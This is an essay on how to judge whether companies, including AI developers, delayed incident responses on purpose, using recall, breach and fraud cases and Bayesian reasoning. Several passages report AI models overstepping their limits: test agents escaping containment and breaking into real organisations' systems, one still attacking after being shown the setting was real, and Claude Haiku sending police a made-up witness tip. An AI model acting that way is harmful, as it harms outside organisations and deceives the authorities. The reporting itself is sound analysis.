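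The EU code fits this case better because its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks. Counting from 20 July, a first report would have been due on 25 July. But the code deals with models that developers put on the European market, and the main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype, so whether this deadline applied is also arguable. Critics of OpenAI's speed therefore have to rely mostly on the other three standards.

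### Commitments, peers and the usual time to notice an intruder

Companies can rewrite their commitments, so the relevant version is the one in force on the day of the incident. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, KQED reported. The same applies when a company tightens its rules. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for severe alerts after 27 June, so it would be unfair to judge its staff's actions that day by that rule, though fair to apply it to the next alert.

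Comparisons with peers have a different weakness, because outsiders can compare only the incidents they have heard about. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED pointed out that the others' silence did not mean they had had none. News emerged in September that Google's Gemini model had guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Google disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Never disclosing an incident is the slowest response of all. Leaving these incidents out makes the industry look quicker than it is, so any company that does disclose looks slower by comparison.

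Detection has a larger set of cases, because security firms publish figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median was 11 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2024. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. Both firms sell remedies for the problem they measure, so they benefit if the figures alarm customers. IBM also credits heavy use of AI and automation, which it sells, with shortening the process by 80 days.

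The two figures differ so much partly because a few breaches that last for years raise an average but hardly change a median. Mandiant's cases also include many ransomware attacks, in which the attackers announce themselves to get paid.

OpenAI's eight days look normal or even quick by either figure, but both figures are for victims searching for strangers who are usually trying to hide. OpenAI had the advantage of running the agents itself, on its own computers, with a written record of their reasoning. A fairer comparison may be with Hugging Face, which shut the agents out about two days after they got in. Eight days was slow by that comparison, though Hugging Face had the advantage of being where the damage was.

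### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's false murder tip is a good case to judge by all four standards, because the dates are fairly clear and the police complained specifically about the delay.

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

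Anthropic discovered this on 28 September. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while a note at the end of Anthropic's report gives the 8th. Both dates may be honest, since according to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported a notification on the 7th and a meeting the next day. Anthropic published its report on the 9th.

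The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Counting to 7 October, the delay was 81 days, and Anthropic knew about the tip only for the last nine.

No legal deadline seems to apply. The tip injured nobody, and the American definition covers deception of the developer, not of the police. There was no breach of personal data and no sign of the serious harm that the EU rules require. If the deadlines had applied, nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. No deadline in the table would have limited the 72 days.

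Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions a schedule of risk reports every three to six months and an effort to publish separate reports more often. Publishing eleven days after the discovery is well within that schedule. But the schedule is for informing the public about risks in general, and it sets no deadline for notifying outsiders affected by a model.

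Anthropic had made a more relevant commitment earlier, on 30 July, twelve days after the tip. It said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it would expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts for unexpected behaviour. The tip then went unnoticed for another 60 days.

Anthropic did act in that time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by the start of September it had deployed a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and had searched recent transcripts. That search covered models that were not yet released and looked for escapes from test environments and faults in those environments. Haiku 4.5 was already on the market and had not escaped from anything, since its task was to use the live web, so the search was aimed at a different problem. Perhaps Anthropic should have searched more widely,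 but that concerns how careful it was rather than what its motives were.

OpenAI noticed its agents' activity in eight days, while Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip. But OpenAI's agents were moving around its network and carried out thousands of actions, whereas a single form submission triggers no alerts. Anthropic was more forthcoming than Google, which took about four months to disclose its May incident and did so only after a newspaper called. This comparison proves little, because it covers only two peers and neither of their incidents was much like the tip.

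**The company's own record.** Anthropic had handled a more serious problem in July. In hacking tests dating back to April, Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration and got into the systems of three real organisations without Anthropic noticing. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on Thursday 23 July. It found all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on Monday 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

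| | Hacked organisations | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to noticing | About three months for the earliest | 72 days |
| From noticing to telling those affected | 3 days | 9 days |
| From noticing to telling the public | 6 days | 11 days |

Anthropic was slow to notice in both cases, and the July review suggests why. Once somebody ordered a search of a very large archive, it took about a day to find the incidents. Such incidents could evidently be found, but for months nobody had looked for them in the right way. This points to ignorance, and possibly negligence. There is no evidence that anybody at Anthropic knew about the tip before 28 September.

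It is harder to judge whether nine days was slow. Anthropic took three times as long to tell the police as it had taken to tell the hacked organisations, but it wrote that it informed the department "as soon as our technical review was complete". A false tip is also less urgent than stolen passwords, and Anthropic was dealing with several other cases, some involving government agencies that it had to notify.

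A less flattering possibility is that the publication date may have determined when the police heard. When Anthropic contacted them on Wednesday 7 October, it also told them that it planned to publish on the Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). If the publication date did determine the timing, Anthropic knowingly put a complete, orderly announcement ahead of a prompt warning. Knowing when the technical review ended and when Anthropic told the other agencies would help to settle this.

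The delay did little damage, but only because the tip had ended up as spam. Anthropic could not have known that on 28 September without asking the police, and a detective might have been looking for the witness. Calling the police that day and explaining later would have taken very little effort.

### Good reasons to take time

Early explanations are often wrong. In its 30 July post, Anthropic described the three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't do what its makers intend. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. By 9 September, after further tests, Anthropic was calling the models' actions "misaligned", though narrow in scope. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, one of the models still attacked. OpenAI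 also had to correct its first account of what its agents were looking for.

Hurried fixes can fail too. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation rushed out a patch for a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a vast number of programs. The patch was incomplete, and Apache had to issue more within days, so administrators worldwide had to patch their systems again. OpenAI's repair of its software store in early July lasted only two days, and a slower repair might have included a search for other ways out.

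Publishing before a vulnerability is fixed can also help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations partly for this reason and partly because the organisations had asked it to. California's data breach law lets companies delay notifying customers when the police want silence while they investigate.

These are good reasons, but they mostly justify delaying a full explanation or a permanent fix, and seldom justify delaying a warning to the people affected or a pause in the activity. Arnold and Llerena favour stronger reporting laws, but they accept that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, may allow more relaxed deadlines so that companies can concentrate on limiting the damage. Where a quick report would get in the way, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the event is over. The GDPR already works roughly like this,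 as it lets companies supply the details in stages.

Pausing doesn't require much understanding either. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and before it had identified the three incidents. OpenAI's staff could have done the same on 27 June while they worked out what the message board was for.

A company that says it needed the time should be able to show how it used that time. If investigators worked on the Philadelphia tip from 28 September until 7 October, their records will have dates showing this. If the review took two days and the company then held the draft until the other cases in the report were ready, the need to investigate explains only those two days.

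## How often companies delay on purpose: evidence from recalls, data breaches and closed cases

If Anthropic chose when to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip based on its publication date, it did something fairly ordinary. Several studies of large numbers of companies suggest that they release bad news when it suits them. These studies are the closest we have to a base rate, meaning how often something is true in comparable cases. None of them gives the share of slow responses that were deliberate, which would be the most helpful figure.

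### What the studies of timing found

Managers usually learn of bad news before investors do. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) looked for signs that managers delay releasing it. If managers release good news immediately, some of it will affect the share price before the formal announcement, which then causes only a small rise. If they hold back bad news until too much has built up, the announcement causes a sharp drop. The study used dividend changes and companies' own forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of it. Prices fell more after bad news than they rose after good news, and Kothari and his colleagues concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

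Alternatively, investors may react more strongly to losses than to gains, which would produce the same pattern without any delay.

Later work avoids this problem by using a different measure. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping the price will fall. Kim (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, treated unusually heavy short selling as a sign that a company had bad news it had not announced. Companies with more of this short selling disclosed less bad news. This tendency was weaker where companies faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and stronger where managers had more reason to prop up the share price. An innocent explanation such as slow paperwork is therefore harder to believe, because it shouldn't depend on what managers stand to gain.

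Data breaches are closer to AI incidents. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) estimated that companies lost a median of $347 million in market value when they announced a breach on a day with an average amount of competing news, and $85 million when the day was one standard deviation busier. Announcing on the busier day could therefore save a company about three-quarters of the loss.

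The press release for this study, INFORMS's *Firms Time Announcements of Data Breaches to Bury the Bad News* (2022), says that firms "intentionally" stage their announcements around other news. The paper's abstract concludes only that strategic timing "might explain" why earlier studies disagreed about how markets react. The dollar figures by themselves show only that a company would gain from announcing on a busy news day. To show that companies deliberately choose such days, a study would also have to find more announcements on them than expected by chance.

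In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Mukherjee and co-authors analysed 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. They found that 73 percent of the recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster started after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The first company to recall in a cluster suffered a stock market penalty up to 67 percent larger than that of the companies that followed, and the followers' advantage shrank the longer they waited.

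Based on these averages, followers made up roughly 64 percent of all recalls. At most that share could have been hiding behind another company's announcement, and the real number is probably much lower. Carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, so one company's recall can alert the others to a fault in their own cars. A company that then checks its cars and announces a recall three weeks later would be acting diligently. George Ball, a co-author, told his university that carmakers were delaying "either consciously or unconsciously" (Kelley School of Business), so he left open whether they meant to.

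Theory also gives a reason to expect clusters. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) describes research on why many firms release bad news after bad economic news, with no similar surge of good news after good economic news. Investors cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news, so staying silent does it little harm. Once a shock has lowered everyone's expectations, the company's bad news looks better by comparison, and it has less reason to hold it back.

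### From a pattern to one company

Suppose 100 companies announce data breaches over a period in which 30 percent of the days are busy. By chance alone, about 30 of the announcements would fall on busy days. If 45 do, about 15 companies have probably moved their announcements. But we cannot tell from the data which 15, so an accusation against any one of the 45 would more likely be wrong than right.

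These studies also measure something narrower than most accusations allege. They cover disclosure lag, meaning how long a company takes to tell people about a problem, and provide little evidence about companies that leave a fault unrepaired. The delays in the recall study last weeks. Companies benefit from them through a better share price, but xAI had no publicly traded shares in January 2026. The evidence makes it quite believable that a company would hold an awkward announcement until a convenient day, but gives much less support to the claim that companies let harm continue for months because they profit from it.

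Foerderer recommends allowing as little leeway as possible, because longer deadlines give companies more room to plan (TUM School of Management, 2022). Short deadlines would work whether or not anyone could prove intent in a particular case.

### General Motors: neglect, then waiting

Documents and trials have established the causes of a few long delays. The best documented is General Motors' delay in recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, the key turned so easily that a driver's knee could knock it out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from working, but it recalled no cars for the defect until February 2014. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told Congress that year, "I cannot tell you why it took so long" (quoted in Astvansh,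 Ball and Josefy, 2022).

The next year GM settled with federal prosecutors and admitted that a detailed statement of facts was true. The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes the statement, which readers can use to compare what outsiders could see with what GM's staff knew.

| Date | What outsiders could see | What GM's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Reporters stall Cobalts by bumping the key. GM says this is not a safety problem | Two safety executives reproduce the fault. One keeps the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers so that the regulator will not notice it |
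| April 2006 | Nothing | An engineer improves the switch in new cars but keeps the old part number |
| 2007 | A police report and an Indiana University study link the switch to airbag failures in a fatal crash. The regulator asks GM about such failures | An engineer starts tracking the crashes. The investigations group does not follow up |
| Spring 2012 | A crash victim's lawyers find the dealer bulletin and blame the switch | Engineers test scrapped cars, at first with fish scales from a bait shop, and reach the same conclusion |
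| October 2012 | GM assures the regulator that its recall process is prompt | The switch has not entered that process |
| April 2013 | A lawyer in another case shows the engineer X-rays of the old and new switches | The engineer denies knowing of a change, then takes two switches apart the next day and realises that he must have made it |
| July 2013 | The regulator privately accuses GM of being "slow to act" on defects | GM's outside lawyers advise it to settle the case |
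| November 2013 | GM tells the regulator that recall decisions take 13 days on average | The switch has just entered the process, where the decision will take 87 days |

Much of the middle column was visible only to the regulator or to people suing GM. No single outsider had all of it.

GM first hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. He told the Senate that he had found a lack of urgency and accountability, and engineers who did not understand their own cars (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). Those who studied the stalling in 2004 and 2005 had not realised that turning the key also switched off the airbags. His report also described the "GM nod", in which everybody at a meeting agreed to a plan and then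 did nothing (MPR News, 2014, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*).

In a GM press release kept by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Barra said the report revealed no conspiracy to cover up the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost. An independent reviewer, W. Bradley Wendel, reached a similar conclusion. Writing for the legal site Jotwell in March 2015, he called GM's wrongdoing "negligence and inaction, as opposed to willful frauds". The Center for Auto Safety disagreed, saying in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) that the report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges".

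Six months after Wendel's review, GM admitted that some of its staff had known since about spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. Federal rules gave carmakers five working days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. GM also admitted that staff had kept the matter outside the normal recall process and delayed the recall until the company could "fully package, present, explain, and handle the deadly problem". In their formal charge, prosecutors put it more strongly, alleging that GM wanted to "buy time". Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, said GM had "actively concealed the truth" (Michigan Public (2015)).

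Valukas and the prosecutors disagreed mainly about which events mattered. Valukas emphasised 2013, when GM finally understood that the switch had changed, and counted another ten months until the recall. The prosecutors counted from 2012, when engineers knew that cars on the road were dangerous but couldn't yet explain why newer ones were not. GM didn't need that explanation to recall the older cars. Valukas had also said that he was leaving the question of criminal guilt to others.

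Valukas was not in a neutral position, because GM was paying for his inquiry and prosecutors later addressed the settlement to him and two colleagues at his law firm as GM's lawyers. The settlement is also imperfect evidence, since GM negotiated it to avoid a trial and no jury tested the account in it. But companies have little reason to admit concealment that did not happen, and the settlement includes specific dates and emails.

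GM's delay has more than one explanation. In 2005 the company rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Most of the engineers thought they were weighing cost against a nuisance, which partly supports Barra's claim about safety and cost. But at least one manager had argued that sudden stalling was dangerous and that cost should not matter, and he lost the argument. The delay from 2007 to 2011 looks mostly like neglect.

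The period from spring 2012 fits deliberate delay much better, though not perfectly. Staff wanted an affordable repair and enough spare parts, and a finished repair would have given them both. But they also waited so that they would have an answer ready for every question from the regulator, the press and customers. An executive wrote in December 2013 that the last thing GM needed was to "rush a decision" and announce a defect it couldn't yet fix. That might justify postponing the repair, but not keeping silent while people drove the cars, and one of the 15 deaths occurred during the wait.

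### Volkswagen: eighteen months of wrong answers

GM's staff took years to work out what was wrong, but Volkswagen's engineers knew from the beginning because they had built the fault. The company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test (Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

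In March 2014 Volkswagen learned that West Virginia University researchers had found its cars' nitrogen oxide emissions to be very different on the road than in the laboratory (Automotive Fleet). When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults, and in December 2014 it offered to recall the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, while regulators were withholding approval of its new models. On 18 September the Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company and put the cars' emissions at up to 40 times the legal limit (Congressional Research Service).

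In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that employees chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Oliver Schmidt, who dealt with American regulators for the company, had written to a colleague in spring 2014 that they first had to decide whether to be honest. He later pleaded guilty and received a seven-year prison sentence. During those eighteen months, before this evidence came out, an outsider could reasonably have believed that Volkswagen was struggling with a difficult engineering problem, because diesel exhaust systems are complicated and cars often pollute more on the road than in a laboratory.

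Volkswagen delayed by giving regulators wrong answers. Each one led the regulators to run more tests while the company went on selling cars. More engineers would not have helped, because Volkswagen already knew the cause.

The best visible clue that Volkswagen's delay was deliberate was that its explanations kept failing when others checked them. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to correct their early accounts, but they did so after further investigation, and some of the corrections made them look worse. Volkswagen gave up its explanations when outside tests had made them untenable. It had also written the software, so it was far better placed than the regulators to find the answer, yet for more than a year the regulators made the progress.

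### Uber: no visible delay at all

Almost nobody outside Uber knew about its 2016 data breach, so nobody could have accused the company of responding slowly. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling on Uber's former security chief, describes how the breach stayed hidden for over a year.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a 2014 data breach at Uber when hackers got in by much the same route in October 2016. They downloaded the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which described the theft as "research". They made the payment through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws.

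Sullivan had recently testified to the FTC about how Uber protected its data. His team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly" after what the company had told the agency. Sullivan approved further statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted, although the hackers had found unencrypted data. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but said that no data had been downloaded. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

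A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. To convict him, it had to find that he intentionally tried to obstruct the investigation, so this is a rare case in which a court determined why someone stayed silent. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today (2025)). The appeal court upheld the conviction, and Sullivan asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review it (Supreme Court's *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026)).

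The verdict concerns only Sullivan. He told Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, that the hackers had signed, but he did not inform Uber's general counsel. Whether his purpose was also Uber's depends on the rules for when employees' knowledge and aims count as the company's.

### Which signs would have pointed the right way

The length of a delay is a poor guide to whether it was deliberate. GM was slow for about a decade, and neglect explains most of that time well enough. Whether the company stood to gain is not a much better guide, because GM, Volkswagen and Uber all had something to gain by staying quiet, as does nearly every company with bad news.

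Departures from a company's own routine are more telling. GM normally put suspected defects through a series of committees. It sent the switch to the first of these promptly in 2005, when everyone thought the fault was minor, but held it back in 2012, when engineers knew it could kill. We would expect a company that is merely slow to handle a more serious problem at least as fast as a less serious one. Uber also departed from its routine when it used a bug bounty to pay for stolen data. Outsiders could not see either departure at the time.

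What a company tells a regulator is another good sign of whether a delay was deliberate. GM described its recall process as prompt while keeping a known defect out of it, and Uber made false statements about encryption. Carelessness explains a late answer more easily than one that somebody in the company knew was false. Outsiders often can't tell that a statement is false until much later, but they can record exactly what the company said and when.

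In OpenAI's case, this suggests asking whether the alert of 27 June went through the usual incident procedure, and whether staff had paused other tests after less serious alerts. If they normally paused tests but made an exception for this one, that would be far stronger evidence of a deliberate delay than another estimate of what OpenAI stood to gain. There is no public evidence of such an exception.

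Picking out signs this way has a weakness, because it starts from three cases whose outcome is known. Companies that delay innocently also bypass committees and make false statements by mistake, and nobody has counted how often they do.

### The Ford Pinto and the wrong memo

The GM, Volkswagen and Uber cases rest on internal documents, which are usually the best evidence of intent, but people can still misread them badly. The most famous example involves the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind.

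In 1977, *Mother Jones* magazine made notorious a Ford memo comparing safety improvements costing $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in all, with the $49.5 million value of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. According to the usual story, the memo shows Ford calculating that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than repairing the Pinto.

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz found that Ford had prepared the memo for the federal safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from the whole American industry. The figure of $200,000 per life came from the regulator. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, after the Pinto had gone on sale, so it could not have guided the original design. The judge in the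 best-known Pinto trial did not let the jury see it.

Schwartz did not conclude that Ford was innocent. The jury saw other evidence that Ford knew of cheap ways to protect the tank and had turned them down, partly to save money. That evidence included a 1971 Ford report, now little remembered, that recommended putting off protective equipment for fuel tanks until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The report supports a claim of deliberate delay much more directly than the famous memo does.

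A leaked document therefore needs the same checks as a date in a timeline: who wrote it, for whom, about which product and before which decision. If a spreadsheet from an AI company puts a price on harm, the same figures could appear in a plan to tolerate the harm or in an appendix to a response to a regulator's consultation.

### Why closed cases exaggerate intent

The GM, Volkswagen and Uber cases became well documented because somebody was hiding something, so they are poor evidence that slow companies are usually hiding something. According to a footnote in the GM settlement, Congress set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect on time. Prosecutors could charge GM only because its conduct also broke laws against concealing facts from the government and defrauding customers. They would have had no criminal case against a carmaker that reported just as late through disorganisation,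 and there would probably be no record comparable to the 41 million documents in the GM case.

Closed cases can greatly overstate how often companies delay on purpose. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 slow responses, 50 are deliberate. Investigators establish the cause in 20 of those 50, because deception attracts prosecutors, but in only 10 of the other 950. Deliberate delays then make up two-thirds of the 30 closed cases, but only 5 percent of all the slow responses.

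Court records are biased in the other direction too, because they leave out incidents that companies successfully hid. Uber's breach might have stayed secret if the company had kept its old chief executive. Hidden incidents are also missing from any list of responses that looked slow, because outsiders never learned of them. They therefore matter much more for estimating how often companies hide incidents than for judging whether a visibly slow company meant to be slow.

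Estimating a proper base rate would require a random sample of slow responses and the internal records for each. Nobody has such a sample for AI incidents. Until then, it seems reasonable to start with a fairly low probability that a company prolonged a harm for months on purpose, and a considerably higher probability that it chose a convenient day to announce the harm.

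## Weighing the evidence with probabilities

Suppose an investigator starts with a 10 percent probability that a company delayed on purpose, and a former employee then leaks an incriminating email. Bayes' rule gives how far that probability should rise, provided the investigator can estimate how likely such an email would be if the delay was deliberate and if it was not.

King's *Bayes Theorem for lawyers* explains the rule with an island of 100 motorcyclists, 20 of whom took part in a riot. Fifteen of the rioters ride Yamahas, and so do ten of the 80 innocent people. Before the police learn that their suspect rides a Yamaha, the odds that he is a rioter are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Three-quarters of the rioters ride Yamahas but only one-eighth of the innocent do, so a rioter is six times as likely to ride one. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by six gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent.

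The six is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if another is. The rule in its odds form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however damning the evidence sounds, and a ratio below 1 counts against the explanation. People who accuse a company usually estimate only one of the two probabilities in the ratio. They correctly point out that a company profiting from the harm would take three weeks to respond, but an understaffed company might well take three weeks too. The delay strengthens the accusation only if it is more likely from a company profiting from the harm than from an understaffed one.

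### An invented example

In the voice-cloning company's second incident, fraudsters start using its tool to imitate bank managers, and the company takes ten days to block them. This example is invented, including the probabilities.

The starting probabilities are 10 percent that the company delayed deliberately, 30 percent that it made a knowing trade-off, and 60 percent that it was merely slow, because it didn't know or couldn't act faster. The 10 percent is a guess, informed by the recall and data breach studies and the closed cases.

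With three explanations, the easiest method is to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then scale the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.1 that the company was stalling, 0.3 that it had other priorities and 0.6 that it was slow. Suppose also that a delay of this length has a probability of 0.8 under the first explanation, 0.7 under the second and 0.5 under the third. The products are 0.08, 0.21 and 0.30, which add up to 0.59. Dividing each by 0.59 gives about 14, 36 and 51 percent.

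Two more pieces of evidence then come out. A journalist obtains an internal warning from the second day of the fraud, on which a manager wrote that the problem could wait because a fix would hurt revenue. It also turns out that an advertiser in the company's free app complained about a fault during the same ten days, and the engineers fixed it that afternoon.

| | Deliberate delay | Knowing trade-off | Slowness |
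|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of a ten-day delay | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the delay | 14% | 36% | 51% |
| Chance of the warning set aside for revenue | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Probability after the warning | 37% | 58% | 6% |
| Chance of the same-day fix for the advertiser | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Final probability | 55% | 43% | 1% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 percent because of rounding.)

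The delay raises the probability of deliberate delay by only four percentage points, and slowness is still the most probable explanation. The warning changes the probabilities much more, because a company that was merely slow would very rarely have such a document. The probability of this evidence is not quite zero if the company was merely slow, since the journalist could have misread the document, as readers misread the Ford Pinto memo.

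The probability of the trade-off explanation falls from 58 to 43 percent at the last step. The advertiser's quick fix is three times as likely under a trade-off as under slowness, but it is even more likely under deliberate delay. Evidence consistent with an explanation can therefore make that explanation less probable if the evidence fits another one better.

Together, the three items are 240 times more probable under deliberate delay than under slowness, but only about four times more probable than under a trade-off. An outsider with this evidence could say with some confidence that the company was not just slow, but a claim that it wanted the delay would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This difficulty is probably common in real cases, because most documents showing that a company knew about a problem would exist whether it wanted the delay or accepted it as a trade-off.

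### Changing the numbers

Someone who trusts the company more, or less, would start elsewhere. The table keeps the evidence the same and changes only the starting point.

| Observer | Start: deliberate / trade-off / slowness | End: deliberate / trade-off / slowness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2% / 28% / 70% | 21% / 76% / 3% |
| As above | 10% / 30% / 60% | 55% / 43% / 1% |
| Suspicious | 30% / 30% / 40% | 79% / 21% / under 1% |

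All three observers end up agreeing that the company was not merely slow, but they still disagree about whether it delayed on purpose. To agree on that, they would need evidence that distinguishes much better between deliberate delay and a trade-off.

The other numbers are just as open to argument. An executive who was delaying on purpose might avoid putting that in writing. If so, the warning might be no more probable under deliberate delay than under a trade-off, say 0.3 for both. That change alone makes the final figures 42 percent for deliberate delay and 56 percent for a trade-off, so a trade-off becomes the more probable explanation.

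This is a serious objection to using numbers at all. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, applied Bayes' rule in full to a case study and concluded that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote of "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They still thought the exercise was useful for finding exactly where people who reach different conclusions disagree. In the example, two critics arguing about the company's character might find that they actually disagree about whether guilty executives write things down. That is a smaller question, and the closed cases provide some evidence on it, since GM's and Volkswagen's staff wrote down a surprising amount.

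The result also depends on which explanations are on the list. The example leaves out wilful blindness, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero that no evidence can raise. A real assessment should give wilful blindness at least a few percent.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the explanations is true. Long delays often have several causes, as GM's did. The political scientist David Collier makes a similar point in a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), where he refers readers to later work on rival explanations that can be true together. Running the calculation separately for each period of a delay avoids most of the problem.

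### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know which explanation is true, learning about one piece would not change the probability of the others. In practice, the pieces often overlap and so are not independent.

The worst error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a former employee of the voice-cloning company tells a newspaper that managers put revenue first, but knows this only from reading the leaked warning. Counting the interview as a second piece of evidence with the same probabilities would raise the probability of deliberate delay from 37 to 51 percent, though the interview adds no new information. This mistake is easy to make with press coverage, because ten articles may all depend on one document.

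Partial overlap between pieces of evidence is harder to spot. The warning has already shown that this company puts revenue first, so its speed in helping an advertiser is less surprising, whatever the reason for the delay. Given the warning, the probability of the same-day fix might be 0.6 under deliberate delay, 0.5 under the trade-off and 0.4 under the remaining explanation, instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability of deliberate delay is then 41 percent, and that of the trade-off is 54 percent. Treating the two items as independent would have wrongly made deliberate delay look like the best explanation.

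Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. An investigator would learn more from one engineer's calendar and an unrelated customer's complaint than from five colleagues who heard a story at the same meeting.

### Four tests from political science

Most people will never assign numbers to a leaked email, but political scientists use a less demanding version of the same reasoning called process tracing, which uses evidence from within a single case to choose between explanations of it. Collier sets out four tests, which build on categories by Stephen Van Evera, and applies them to a Sherlock Holmes story about a murdered racehorse trainer. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

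The table applies them to the claim that a company delayed deliberately, starting from 10 percent. The probabilities are invented again.

| Test | Evidence to look for | Chance of finding it if the delay was deliberate / if not | If found, 10% becomes | If not found, 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The response took ten days | 80% / 57% | 14% | 5% |
| Hoop | Somebody who could have acted knew of the harm during the delay | 99% / 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
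| Smoking gun | A leaked message orders staff to hold back a finished fix until the investor report closes | 20% / 0.5% | 82% | 8% |
| Doubly decisive | A court obtains the complete records of the fix, and they contain such an order | 95% / 1% | 91% | 0.6% |

The claim that a slow response was deliberate has to pass a hoop test, which it fails if nobody at the developer knew about the problem. Passing is only weak evidence for the claim, because somebody also knew in most of the innocent cases. A smoking gun, such as a message showing that the delay was deliberate, almost settles the matter, but failing to find one is very weak evidence against the claim because most such messages never leak.

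The last two rows both concern an order to hold back the fix, but differ in how thoroughly somebody has searched for it. Not finding an order is very weak evidence of innocence while outsiders depend on leaks, but strong evidence once a court has the complete records. This is a good reason to postpone a verdict when lawsuits are likely to produce the records anyway.

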